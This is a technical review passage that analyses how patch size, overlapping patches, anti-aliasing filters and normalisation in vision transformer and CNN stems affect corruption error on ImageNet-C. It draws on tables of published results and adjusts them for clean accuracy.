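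Patch size cannot be the whole explanation, because ConvNeXt-T has the same patch size as Swin-T and uses the same compute, yet its normalised mCE is 8.8 points lower and slightly below that of DeiT-S. ConvNeXt-T's unnormalised error is 41.6%, which is also lower than Swin-T's 48.4% or 44.6%, calculated from two conflicting reported accuracies. Normalised mCE varies by 13.7 points among the three small models with 4-pixel patches, which is more than the gap between PVT-Small and DeiT-S.

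ConvNeXt-T is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a wide first kernel is what lowers corruption error. Widening Swin's first kernel without changing its grid removed about two thirds of its disadvantage relative to DeiT, but ConvNeXt has no such disadvantage even though its first kernel is as narrow as Swin's original one. Its 7×7 convolutions may make up for the narrow stem, much as larger kernels reduced the benefit of large patches in the ResNet experiments. If so, a narrow first kernel raises corruption error mainly when later layers do not mix neighbouring features well.

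Swin's attention windows are another possible factor. When Mao and colleagues restricted attention in DeiT-Ti to local windows, clean accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.1%, and accuracy under a one-step adversarial attack fell from 22.3% to 21.0%. They suspect that the windows prevent the network from relating distant parts of the image. However, accuracy fell less under attack than on clean images, and adversarial attacks are a poor proxy for corruptions such as fog or JPEG compression.

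The size of Swin-T's disadvantage is uncertain. On the plain scale, it trails DeiT-S by either 5.6 or 1.8 points, depending on which of the two accuracies is used. Morrison and colleagues put it 2.9 points behind, at 50.7% against 47.8%, on their own two-severity scale. DeiT-S does better in all these sources, so Swin-T's disadvantage itself is fairly certain.

For larger models, whether Swin or DeiT has the lower corruption error depends on which version of Swin is tested. In the table above, Swin-B's normalised mCE is 5.9 points higher than DeiT-B's. Morrison and colleagues find the reverse, with an error of 38.5% for Swin-B and 42.3% for DeiT-B, although the architectures and patches are the same in both comparisons. The larger Swin-L is the best of their 20 models, at 34.6%. Pretraining is a much more likely reason for Swin's lead than its shifting windows, which they suggest are responsible.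 Their Swin-B has a clean accuracy of 84.9%, well above the 83.4% it reaches when trained on ImageNet alone, so it was almost certainly pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

Training augmentation makes comparisons with other studies even harder. Mao and colleagues point out that RandAugment, a set of random image alterations used to train DeiT, overlaps with the corruptions in ImageNet-C and may make comparisons unfair. Chen and colleagues leave RandAugment out of their basic training. A comparison of DeiT-S with their ViT-S/8 would therefore reflect augmentation as much as patch size, even after allowing for the different number of corruption types.

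### Patches smaller than 4 pixels

Later work has moved towards much smaller patches. In 2025, Wang, Yu and colleagues found that the base-sized Adventurer's clean accuracy improved steadily as patches shrank. The tiny and small versions also improved, and the tiny version gained the most. At 224×224, its accuracy rises from 78.2% with 16-pixel patches to 81.9% with single-pixel patches, nearly twice the gain of the base-sized version. Smaller patches also improved object detection and the labelling of every pixel in a scene.

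The main experiments in that study all use unaltered images, so they don't measure corruption error. The Mixer results are a good reason not to assume that the gains carry over to corrupted images. However, Wang, Yu and colleagues trained their ViTs with DeiT's recipe, which has much stronger augmentation than the basic training of Chen and colleagues. The stronger augmentation may protect small patches from overfitting the way SAM does. Scoring their existing networks on ImageNet-C would take little compute compared with the roughly 50,000 GPU-hours that the experiments took.

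Smaller patches are not always better, even on clean images. *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (Dehghan, Woitek and Mahbod, 2026) reports balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, for pretrained transformers fine-tuned on 12 medical datasets. On 28×28 images, patches of 1, 2 or 4 pixels generally did best. The paper also tests whether this holds at higher resolution by training ViT-Tiny on 224×224 slices from abdominal CT scans and on 64×64×64 scans of blood vessels in the brain.

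For the CT slices, balanced accuracy peaked at 77.8% with 4-pixel patches and fell to 72.0% with single pixels. Patches of 32 pixels reached 77.2% with about one fifty-sixth of the compute of 4-pixel patches. For the blood vessels, where patches are small cubes, accuracy rose steadily as patches shrank, reaching 81.0% at a single pixel.

The peak at 4 pixels does not refute the 2025 results. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained from scratch on more than a million photographs, whereas the CT dataset has about 14,000 training images and the transformer was pretrained on ImageNet. A transformer pretrained on much larger patches may adapt badly to one-pixel tokens. Dehghan and colleagues tested on the datasets' own images without adding noise, blur or other corruptions, so their patch-size results are not direct evidence about corruption error.

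They also tested FlexiViT, a vision transformer pretrained with randomly varied patch sizes. It can run at several patch sizes because its patch embedding is resized to fit. On the 28×28 CT slices, FlexiViT's balanced accuracy varied by 5.6 to 7.9 points across patch sizes, compared with 11.4 to 25.2 points for the other architectures. It gained little from patches of 4 pixels or less, which are smaller than any used in its pretraining.

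Running one FlexiViT on ImageNet-C at patch sizes of 8, 16 and 32 pixels would test how patch size affects corruption error while keeping the training data, the recipe and nearly all the weights the same, which is not possible with separately trained models. Compute would still rise as the patches shrink, and the result would apply to a network trained to tolerate many patch sizes, not to one specialised for a single size.

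## Explanations from filtering and aliasing, and tests of them

A stem is a set of filters, so most explanations of its effect on corruption error come from signal processing. Wide patches may average noise away, stems with few outputs may discard the detail that corruptions damage, and coarse sampling may cause aliasing. These explanations predict different answers to which stems reduce error and on which corruptions, so existing results can partly test them.

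### What a patch filter does to pixel noise

Suppose the pixels of a patch have clean values $x_i$, and each also carries independent noise $n_i$ with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A linear filter with weights $w_i$ outputs

$$y = \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_i w_i n_i .$$

The second sum is the noise in the output, and its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. A filter that averages one colour over a 16×16 patch gives each of the 256 pixels a weight of 1/256, which reduces the noise to σ/16 and leaves the average brightness unchanged. Averaging over a 4×4 patch reduces the noise only to σ/4.

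Filters for fine detail benefit much less. One that subtracts a pixel from its neighbour has weights of 1 and −1, so its output noise is √2 σ, more than the noise in either pixel. The best linear filter for a pattern has weights proportional to the pattern. At a given contrast, its response relative to the noise grows with the square root of the number of pixels the pattern covers. Stripes that fill a 16×16 patch therefore gain 16-fold, as a smooth area does, but an eye corner covering nine pixels gains only threefold, whatever the patch size.

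Large patches and convolutional stems both allow a network to average pixels without forcing it to. A 3×3 kernel with zeros in one row and one column can average a 2×2 block, and four such layers at stride 2 give the exact mean of a 16×16 patch. If all nine weights in every layer are equal, the combined 31×31-pixel window cuts the noise about 24-fold. 16×16 patches therefore have no advantage in averaging over the convolutional stem that Wang and colleagues used as a control, but the networks with patches had clearly lower corruption error.

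The non-linear functions between the convolutions may be responsible. The common function ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ therefore has a mean of about 0.4σ after ReLU, and later averaging does not remove that shift. A stem that picks out fine detail, applies ReLU and only then averages will respond to noise much as it responds to texture. Max pooling, as in the ResNet stem, has a similar effect because the largest of several noisy values tends to be too high. A patchify stem sums the whole patch before any non-linear function. Removing the non-linear functions from the convolutional stem would test this conjecture.

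### Whether the stem has to lose information

The stem of ViT-B/16 has as many outputs as inputs, so later layers could in principle recover every pixel, including the noise, unless training makes the stem's matrix degenerate. If the matrix is not degenerate, any protection ViT-B/16 has against noise must come from later layers not using some of the stem's features.

The stems in the ResNets of Wang and colleagues probably have only 96 output channels. The table shows how many values each stem outputs on that assumption, compared with 150,528 in the input. The errors are averages over the four ResNet variants, and those for the patchify stems come from the paper's main results.

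| Stem | Output | Numbers leaving the stem | Share of input | Plain corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 56×56×96 | 301,056 | 200% | 48.7% |
| Patchify, p = 4 | 56×56×96 | 301,056 | 200% | 49.4% |
| Patchify, p = 8 | 28×28×96 | 75,264 | 50% | 46.4% |
| Patchify, p = 16 | 14×14×96 | 18,816 | 12.5% | 43.6% |
| Convolutional | 14×14×96 | 18,816 | 12.5% | 48.0% |

At p = 16 the stem has 96 filters for the 768 numbers in a patch, so changes along at least 672 of the 768 independent directions have no effect on its output. Independent noise spreads evenly over all 768 directions, and a stem with orthogonal filters would block seven eighths of the noise energy. Photographs lose much less, because most of their energy is in smooth patterns. If the stem used its filters for the smoothest patterns, with a third of them for each colour, it would remove stripes with a period below about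 5 or 6 pixels.

Among the patchify stems, corruption error falls as the number of outputs falls, as this account predicts. But the convolutional stem has the same number of outputs as the 16×16 patchify stem (18,816), and its error is 4.4 points higher, close to that of the ResNet stem. A small output is therefore not enough by itself to produce low corruption error.

A weaker version of the account is still possible, in which the limit that matters is on what a *linear* stem can pass on. The convolutional stem's clean accuracy is 1.4 points higher, so it evidently puts more useful detail into the same number of features. Its non-linear layers can detect an edge or a texture and then record its presence, whereas a linear stem can only take weighted sums of pixels. This version assumes that corruption easily disturbs the extra detail.

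### How aliasing arises

If the brightness along a row of pixels follows a cosine that repeats every 5 pixels, keeping every fourth pixel gives the samples 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 and 1. A cosine that repeats every 20 pixels gives the same samples, so later layers receive the same input for both patterns. A sampling grid can represent only patterns whose period is at least two sampling steps, here 8 pixels. Patterns finer than this, which is called the Nyquist limit, turn into false coarse ones.

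The standard remedy is to blur the signal before sampling it. The next table shows how much of the false pattern, and how much of a real 20-pixel pattern, remains after two simple blurs.

| Filter before keeping every fourth value | 5-pixel stripes, seen as 20-pixel stripes | Real 20-pixel stripes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Mean of 4 pixels | 25% | 94% |
| Weights 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 over 7 pixels | 6% | 88% |

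The mean of four pixels is the best-known filter that fits in a 4-pixel patch. The seven-pixel filter overlaps its neighbours at stride 4, and its extra width lets it suppress the false stripes four times as strongly as the mean does while weakening the real ones only slightly. *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues, 2020) notes that the ideal filter is infinitely wide. Engineers therefore use approximations such as the Gaussian.

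Sampling theory fits neural networks imperfectly. On a 14×14 grid, the Nyquist limit is a period of 32 pixels, so a ViT that removed all finer detail would retain only a blurry thumbnail of the image. It keeps this detail by computing hundreds of features for each patch. Each feature map alone contains aliasing, but together they can still distinguish 5-pixel stripes from 20-pixel stripes. Patterns become ambiguous only if there are too few features or if later layers process a feature map as if it were a small image.

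The aliasing and averaging explanations also favour different stems. Averaging depends on the kernel's width, whatever the stride. Avoiding aliasing requires a kernel that is wide relative to its stride, which is a reason to use overlapping patches but not to prefer 16×16 patches to 4×4 ones. Swin's improvement with a wider kernel fits both explanations because the stride stayed at 4, but the improvement of ResNets with large patches fits only averaging.

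### Anti-aliasing filters in ResNets

Vasconcelos and colleagues added fixed blur filters to ResNet-50 wherever the grid becomes coarser. This happens in the stem, in the strided convolutions inside blocks, and in some of the skip connections, which carry features around a block. A skip connection that halves the grid's height and width uses a 1×1 convolution at stride 2. This convolution skips three quarters of the positions, and it cannot learn to blur because it processes each remaining position without its neighbours.

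The table gives their results after 90 epochs without extra augmentation. The last three columns are corruption errors on the normalised scale.

| Blur added to | Clean error | Normalised mCE | Noise (mean of three) | Pixelation | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.5% | 71.4 | 70.3 | 80 | 67 |
| Skip connections | 22.9% | 70.9 | 69.3 | 84 | 68 |
| Max pooling in the stem | 23.4% | 72.0 | 71.7 | 84 | 68 |
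| Strided convolutions in blocks | 23.2% | 71.6 | 71.3 | 84 | 67 |
| All three | 22.5% | 70.0 | 69.3 | 81 | 66 |

The full set of filters lowers normalised mCE by 1.4 points. Clean error also falls by a full point, so most of the gain probably comes from higher accuracy. (The paper's text gives the final clean error as 23.0%, but its table lists that figure for an earlier method.) More than a third of the fall in mCE comes from frost, where the score drops from 69 to 62. No other version in these runs scored below 67 on frost, so some of that drop may be chance.

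Blurring in the stem did not help by itself. Applied to max pooling, it raised normalised mCE by 0.6 points. Every blur tested around the 7×7 convolution lowered clean accuracy, from 76.5% to between 74.6% and 76.2%. The paper explains that a 7×7 kernel is already large enough to learn a blur if one is useful. The best results came from blurring in the skip connections, which come after the stem.

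The results for individual corruptions fit the aliasing explanation poorly. Pixelation creates sharp, regular edges, so it should be among the first corruptions to improve, but it got worse in every version. With RandAugment and 180 epochs of training, the full set of filters lowered normalised mCE from 67.4 to 65.5. Under this training recipe, pixelation improved by 4 points and glass blur by 6, while the average for noise did not change. If the filters worked mainly by removing aliasing, which corruptions improve should depend less on the recipe.

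A separate experiment did find a problem in the first layer. It trained ResNet-18 on 84×84 images, most of them shrunk from much larger originals, and measured accuracy on new classes with few examples. A small blur before the first convolution raised average validation accuracy from 75.3% to 77.0%, and changing that layer's stride from 2 to 1 raised it to 77.9%. The stride change did not help on the two sets of drawings that had needed little or no shrinking. Aliasing in the stem may therefore matter most for images with a lot of detail close to the pixel scale, although the experiment used only clean images.

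### Anti-aliasing filters in transformers

Qian, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Blending Anti-Aliasing into Vision Transformer*, smoothed the output of attention. Their module mixes eight fixed filters, mostly Gaussians of different shapes, in proportions that a small layer sets for each image, and then applies batch normalisation. They put the module only in early blocks because smoothing later ones lowered accuracy.

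In Swin-T, normalised mCE fell from 60.7 to 59.8 and clean accuracy rose from 81.2% to 82.0%, while FLOPs rose from 4.5 to 4.6 billion. Using the conversion rate from DeiT-S, the drop in mCE corresponds to about 0.7 points of plain error, slightly less than the 0.8-point gain on clean images. The drop is also small compared with the differences between the baseline scores that papers report for Swin-T.

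Placing the same module directly after the patch embedding reduced clean accuracy from 79.8% to 79.5% in DeiT-S and from 81.2% to 81.0% in Swin-T. Qian and colleagues did not report ImageNet-C results for that placement. It is also a poor test of aliasing in the stem, because the patch embedding has already sampled the image, and blurring after sampling cannot separate false coarse patterns from real ones. The overlap experiments are more relevant because a wider patch kernel acts before sampling.

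Qian and colleagues also tried the module in T2T-ViT, whose stem already has overlapping windows. Clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points, compared with 0.8 in Swin-T and 0.9 in DeiT-S. The smaller gain is consistent with overlap having already removed some of the aliasing, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence.

### Fourier tests of overlapping patches

To find the frequencies at which their modified transformers improve, Tian and colleagues added noise to the test images at one spatial frequency at a time and plotted the error rates as a heatmap. Low frequencies correspond to broad, smooth variations and high frequencies to fine ones.

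The original Swin-T is vulnerable to high-frequency noise. Overlapping patches reduce this vulnerability somewhat. Convolutions in the feed-forward layers reduce it much more and also help at low frequencies. Both changes have effects in the direction that the filtering and aliasing explanations predict, but the larger effect comes from layers after the stem.

In a second test, Tian and colleagues removed high frequencies from 5,000 validation images, using cutoff radii from 20 to 60 cycles per image. The finest remaining stripes had periods of about 11 pixels at the lowest cutoff and 4 pixels at the highest. DeiT-S with both overlap and convolutional feed-forward layers was more accurate on these images than the original. They did not test overlap alone, so the convolutional feed-forward layers could account for the whole improvement.

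Even the strongest filter in this test leaves patterns with periods well below 32 pixels, the Nyquist limit of DeiT's grid. The test therefore measures how much a network depends on detail within patches. This is reasonable to measure for noise and blur, but it differs from aliasing.

### Which corruptions should improve

DeiT-S's scores by corruption type allow a more direct check. If overlap worked by averaging noise over more pixels, wider kernels should help more. Compared with averaging over 16×16 pixels, averaging over 18×18 leaves 11% less noise and averaging over 24×24 leaves 33% less. But DeiT-S gained 2.9 points on noise, on the normalised scale, with the 18×18 kernel and 2.6 with the 24×24 kernel. Averaging is therefore a poor explanation for the benefit of overlap in DeiT-S, even though noise is one of the corruptions that improved.

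Pixelation and JPEG compression improved most, and again a one-pixel border was enough. Patch alignment may be part of the reason. JPEG compression works on 8×8 blocks, and ImageNet-C stores its images at 224×224, so the edges of 16×16 patches always coincide with the edges of JPEG blocks. Adding a one-pixel border lets a patch include both sides of the block edges at its boundary. Shifting the images by a few pixels before testing would show whether this matters.

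| Explanation | Corruptions that should improve | Results |
|---|---|---|
| A wide kernel averages noise | The three noise types, more so with wider kernels | Noise improves in DeiT-S, but no more at 24×24 than at 18×18 |
| Overlap reduces aliasing | Noise, pixelation and JPEG compression | All three improve in DeiT-S. Fixed blur in ResNet-50 gives mixed results |
| A small output discards fine detail | The same three, and probably blur | Average error falls with large patches but hardly at all with a convolutional stem of the same output size |
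| Normalisation keeps the scale of the features constant | Contrast, and to some extent brightness | Contrast improves in fine-tuned ViTs, outside ImageNet-C |

None of the filtering accounts explains why DeiT-S also improved on the contrast corruption, since lowering contrast adds no fine detail. They also don't explain why results on elastic distortion got slightly worse. There are no results by corruption for the ResNets with large patches, so the third row relies on averages.

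Even a clear pattern across corruptions would leave the cause uncertain. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned DeiT-S on images with speckle noise, its ImageNet-C accuracy rose by 5.1 points. Accuracy on the 12 corruptions other than noise rose by 3.5 points, which implies a gain of about 11 points on noise. Training on one kind of fine disturbance evidently helps with quite different corruptions too. A stem that only reduced sensitivity to noise might therefore also lower the error on fog or blur.

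### Normalisation before the positional embedding

Error under contrast corruption may depend on the positional embedding, a part of the stem unrelated to kernel width. A transformer adds this learned vector to each token to mark where the patch was in the image. The vector stays fixed while the patch features grow and shrink with the image's contrast. *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) argues that this mismatch makes ViT fragile.

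Let X be the patch features, E the positional embedding and LN layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each token to a standard mean and spread. The original and modified inputs to the first block are

$$\mathrm{LN}(X+E) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{LN}(X)+E).$$

If contrast multiplies X by a, the first expression changes because E's share of the sum changes. The second stays the same, since LN(aX) = LN(X). The paper extends this result to brightness shifts, but the proof holds only if every feature shifts by the same amount. Brightening a patch shifts each feature by an amount that depends on the sum of its filter's weights, so normalisation removes only part of the shift.

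The experiments compared four convolutional networks with ViT-L and Swin-L, after fine-tuning on photographs of cars and dogs. ViT-L was about as robust as the others to most alterations but lost far more accuracy when contrast increased. Adding an extra normalisation step to ViT brought it close to the convolutional networks. Swin, which already has this step, did not have the weakness, and neither did a ViT that receives its features from a ResNet.

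The paper has no ImageNet-C results, and ImageNet-C's contrast corruption lowers contrast instead of raising it. The argument should also apply to lowered contrast, with the positional embedding too strong instead of too weak. But contrast is one of 15 corruptions, so a 6-point improvement on it would lower normalised mCE by only 0.4 points. Models fine-tuned from DeiT were also less fragile than those from ViT, probably because DeiT's augmentation already includes changes in contrast.

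### Stems under adversarial training

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared patchify and convolutional stems in networks trained on adversarial images. During training, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255. The paper also tested the networks against two kinds of attack not used in training. An ℓ2 attack limits the sum of squared changes, while an ℓ1 attack limits the sum of absolute changes and can therefore concentrate on a few pixels.

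The table gives accuracy after 300 epochs. Isotropic ConvNeXt has convolutional blocks but keeps a 14×14 grid throughout, like a ViT.

| Network | Stem | Clean | Trained attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Patchify, p = 16 | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patchify, p = 16 | 69.0% | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
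| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 70.2% | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Patchify, p = 4 | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

The convolutional stem does better in every column, by 10 points or more on ℓ2 attacks. It increases FLOPs by 8% in ViT-S, 9% in Isotropic ConvNeXt-S and 3% in ConvNeXt-T, which seems far too little to explain such gaps. The advantage is smaller in large networks. ConvNeXt-B gained less than 0.1 points on the trained attack after 50 epochs, and ViT-B gained 2.6 points on that attack but lost 1.9 on ℓ1 attacks.

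Singh and colleagues then varied the stem of ConvNeXt-T in shorter runs.

| Stem | Clean | Trained attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 stride 4 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| 7×7 stride 4 | 69.8% | 46.6% | 38.4% | 17.6% |
| 7×7 stride 2, then 3×3 stride 2 | 69.6% | 47.6% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
| 5×5 stride 2, then 3×3 stride 2 | 70.2% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 21.2% |
| 3×3 stride 2, then 3×3 stride 2 | 69.5% | 46.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |

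Overlap alone, in the second row, makes almost no difference except on ℓ1 attacks. Among the two-layer stems, ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracy rises as the first kernel gets narrower, whereas a wide first kernel usually helped on ImageNet-C. The comparison has a weakness, since the new stems started from random weights while the rest of each network was already trained. Training the last two versions on clean images first almost eliminated the difference between them.

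*Robust Principles* found more benefit from overlap in adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Accuracy under attack was 30.6% with the ResNet stem, 31.7% with 4×4 patches and 33.1% with a convolutional stem that postpones part of its downsampling. Keeping the 4×4 kernel and reducing its stride to 3, 2 and 1 raised accuracy to 32.4%, 32.8% and 33.2%. A smaller stride also samples the image more finely, so these gains may not come from overlap alone. Widening the ResNet stem from 64 to 96 channels raised accuracy by 1.5 points, more than switching to patches did.

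Neither paper reports ImageNet-C results. Their findings conflict with the corruption experiments mainly at p = 16 in convolutional networks. On a 14×14 grid, Isotropic ConvNeXt-S does better under attack with a convolutional stem, while the ResNets of Wang and colleagues do better on corrupted images with patches. The two cases differ in training, test and width. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has 384 channels, so it compresses each patch much less than a 96-channel stem would.

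An explanation based on the stem alone would have to hold for both clean and adversarial training. Kernel size and stride only determine which filters a stem can learn. Training on clean images does little to encourage a blur, even when the kernels could implement one, while adversarial training penalises any filter that passes on small disturbances. The same stem design can therefore end up with quite different filters, and the layers above it differ in how they use its output.

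## Comparisons at equal clean accuracy and equal compute

A stem that raises clean accuracy should also lower corruption error somewhat, even if it gives no special protection against noise or blur. A fair comparison accounts for this expected drop and for any increase in compute. The stem papers do not estimate the expected drop, so the adjusted figures below are new calculations from their published results.

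### Effective robustness

The standard way to separate the two effects comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The paper illustrates the problem with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both sets, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

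Write acc₁ for a model's accuracy on the standard set, acc₂ for its accuracy on the shifted set, and β(x) for the shifted accuracy that ordinary models reach when their standard accuracy is x. The effective robustness of a model f is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Taori and colleagues estimate β from 78 models that had no special robustness training. They convert both accuracies to logits, ln(x/(1 − x)), and fit a straight line. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

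Relative robustness complements effective robustness (ρ) and measures the change in acc₂ when a model is modified. A modification can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies, which is undesirable. A useful modification raises both effective and relative robustness.

### The error to expect at a given clean accuracy

When two versions of a network are compared against the same line, the height of the line cancels out and only its slope matters. Let A be clean accuracy, E corruption error, and b the number of points by which E normally falls for each point of A. The surplus of a new stem is then

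$$S = (E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{new}}) - b\,(A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}}).$$

A positive surplus means that corruption error fell by more than the change in clean accuracy predicts.

One can calculate the slope b from models that share a design but differ in size. Mao and colleagues report that from DeiT-Ti to DeiT-S, clean accuracy rises from 72.2% to 79.9% and normalised mCE falls from 71.1 to 54.6. So mCE falls by about 2.1 points for each point of clean accuracy gained (16.5 / 7.7). The same calculation is possible for five model families in the benchmark by Tian and colleagues.

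| Family | Smaller pair | Fall in normalised mCE per point | Larger pair | Fall in normalised mCE per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Ti to S | 2.1 | S to B | 3.1 |
| PiT | T to S | 2.0 | S to B | 3.1 |
| PVT, first version | T to S | 2.6 | S to L | 3.6 |
| PVT, second version | B1 to B2 | 3.0 | B2 to B5 | 3.8 |
| Swin | | | T to B | 3.3 |

The trend is curved, with a steeper slope among the more accurate models in all four families that have two pairs. A slope measured on small networks therefore underestimates the slope for large ones. The logit scale is meant to straighten this curve, but it requires plain accuracy on the corrupted images, which Mao and colleagues do not report. A local slope is good enough for small differences in clean accuracy.

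Noise between training runs is a bigger problem for small effects. Clean accuracy also varied across Wang and colleagues' repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 points. An error of 0.2 points in clean accuracy changes the expected mCE by 0.4 to 0.8. It can also change the slopes. The two sources agree on DeiT-B's mCE but list its clean accuracy as 82.0% and 81.8%, and this difference raises the slope between DeiT-S and DeiT-B from 2.9 to 3.1.

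Effective robustness depends most on the choice of reference models. Wang and colleagues list ResNet-50 at 78.4% clean accuracy and 51.2% plain corruption error, and ResNet-200 at 81.7% and 42.2%. A straight line through these two points on logit axes predicts an error of 47.5% at DeiT-S's clean accuracy. DeiT-S has an error of 42.8%, so its effective robustness (predicted minus actual error) is nearly 5 points relative to the ResNets and, by construction, zero relative to a line drawn through DeiT models. Taori and colleagues warn that the baseline may depend on architecture.

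The reference model must also be trained with the same recipe. When Tian and colleagues trained DeiT-S without Mixup, an augmentation that blends pairs of training images, clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points and normalised mCE by 5.4. No stem tested in DeiT-S has changed normalised mCE that much.

A larger model gains capacity as well as accuracy, so a stem that improves accuracy at a fixed size need not follow the size trend. Three changes unrelated to the stem suggest how far off it could be:

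- Going from one attention head to eight in DeiT-Ti, at the same total width, raised clean accuracy from 69.0% to 73.9% and lowered normalised mCE from 79.5 to 67.7. That is 2.4 per point.
- Moving the last two blocks of DeiT-Ti to a 7×7 grid gave 1.6 per point.
- Another 300 epochs of training took DeiT-S to 81.20% and 52.31 in the journal version of the paper by Tian and colleagues, or 1.7 per point.

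Slopes from about 1.6 to 3.8 are therefore defensible, depending on the network, so a result that changes sign within that range is not settled.

### Why retention rate is a poor substitute

Retention rate, the share of clean accuracy that a network keeps on ImageNet-C, is a simpler but imperfect correction, because it can rank a network above one that is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images. Of the DeiT-S models with overlapping patches, the one with four extra pixels on each side has a slightly higher retention rate than the one with a single extra pixel (73.35% against 73.25%), but it is less accurate on clean images (79.77% against 80.45%) and on corrupted ones (about 58.5% against 58.9%).

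It also fails to remove the effect of clean accuracy. If corrupted accuracy C rises by s points for each point of clean accuracy A, the ratio r = C/A changes at the rate

$$\frac{dr}{dA} = \frac{s - r}{A}.$$

Retention stays constant only if s equals r. Between DeiT-S and DeiT-B, s is about 2.5 and r is about 0.7, so retention should rise by roughly 2 points for each point gained in clean accuracy. It rises from 71.65% to 75.87%, though only model size differs. For DeiT-S, the overlapping stem with k = 1 has the best clean accuracy and mCE. It raises retention by 1.6 points, but its gain in clean accuracy alone predicts a rise of about 1.3 points.

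Relative corruption error has a similar weakness. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the basic metrics. Subtracting clean error from corrupted error assumes a slope of 1 on the plain scale. The DeiT and ResNet models above have slopes of 2.5 and 2.7, so a network that only improves along the usual trend gets credit for robustness.

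### Stems and patch sizes in DeiT-Ti

Using a slope of 2.1 considerably changes the interpretation of Mao and colleagues' experiments on DeiT-Ti. The convolutional embedding raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points, so normalised mCE should have fallen by 3.0, but it fell by only 1.9. The table gives the same calculation for the other changes. A negative fall means that mCE rose, and small mismatches are due to rounding.

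| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy | Expected fall in normalised mCE | Observed fall | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional embedding | +1.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 | −1.1 |
| Tokens-to-token embedding | +2.7 | 5.8 | 1.5 | −4.3 |
| 8×8 patches, with two blocks on the finer grid | +1.6 | 3.4 | −5.3 | −8.7 |
| Convolutions in the feed-forward layers | +1.7 | 3.6 | 6.1 | +2.5 |
| Attention restricted to local windows | −3.1 | −6.6 | −5.8 | +0.8 |

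Neither of the two alternative embeddings shows any special resistance to corruption. At the lowest plausible slope, 1.6, the convolutional embedding's expected gain is 2.2 points, slightly more than its actual gain, though the difference is small enough to be noise. The tokens-to-token embedding gains much less than expected at any slope in the range. Both stems do lower corruption error, and they are reasonable choices for someone who wants a more accurate small transformer.

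Networks with smaller patches do worse after matching for clean accuracy and compute. The network with 8×8 patches does 8.7 points worse than expected, and the shortfall is 8.0 points in the pair of networks that end on a 7×7 grid. These are among the largest adjusted differences in the literature on stems, though the finer stages were also narrower.

The row for local windows shows why relative robustness is needed as a second check. The surplus is slightly positive even though the network is worse on both clean and corrupted images. Local windows have been suspected as the reason Swin's corruption error is high for its clean accuracy, but in DeiT-Ti they raised corruption error by no more than the lost clean accuracy predicts. They are therefore unlikely to explain most of Swin's disadvantage, unless they behave differently in a network with several stages.

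Early convolutions in the FAN transformers give a similar result. Based on the trend between FAN's small and base sizes, the small hybrid's extra clean accuracy should have lowered normalised mCE by about 3 points, but the score hardly changed.

### Overlapping patches

Overlapping patches do better than non-overlapping ones. The table uses a slope of 2.6 for DeiT-S, which lies where the two DeiT slopes meet, and 3.3 for both Swin models. Column k gives the number of extra pixels on each side of the patch.

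| Network | k | Clean accuracy | Expected fall in normalised mCE | Observed fall | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 1 | +0.62 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| DeiT-S | 2 | +0.57 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-S | 4 | −0.06 | −0.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Swin-T | 1 | +0.45 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Swin-T | 2 | +0.43 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Swin-T | 4 | +0.36 | 1.2 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Swin-T | 6 | +0.16 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
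| Swin-B | 1 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Swin-B | 2 | −0.31 | −1.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Swin-B | 4 | −0.17 | −0.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Swin-B | 6 | −0.30 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Swin-B with k = 1 gives the most direct comparison. Its clean accuracy is 83.42% both before and after the change, so no slope adjustment is needed, and its normalised mCE falls by 2.85 points. For the wider kernels in Swin-B, matching clean accuracy makes the reduction larger.

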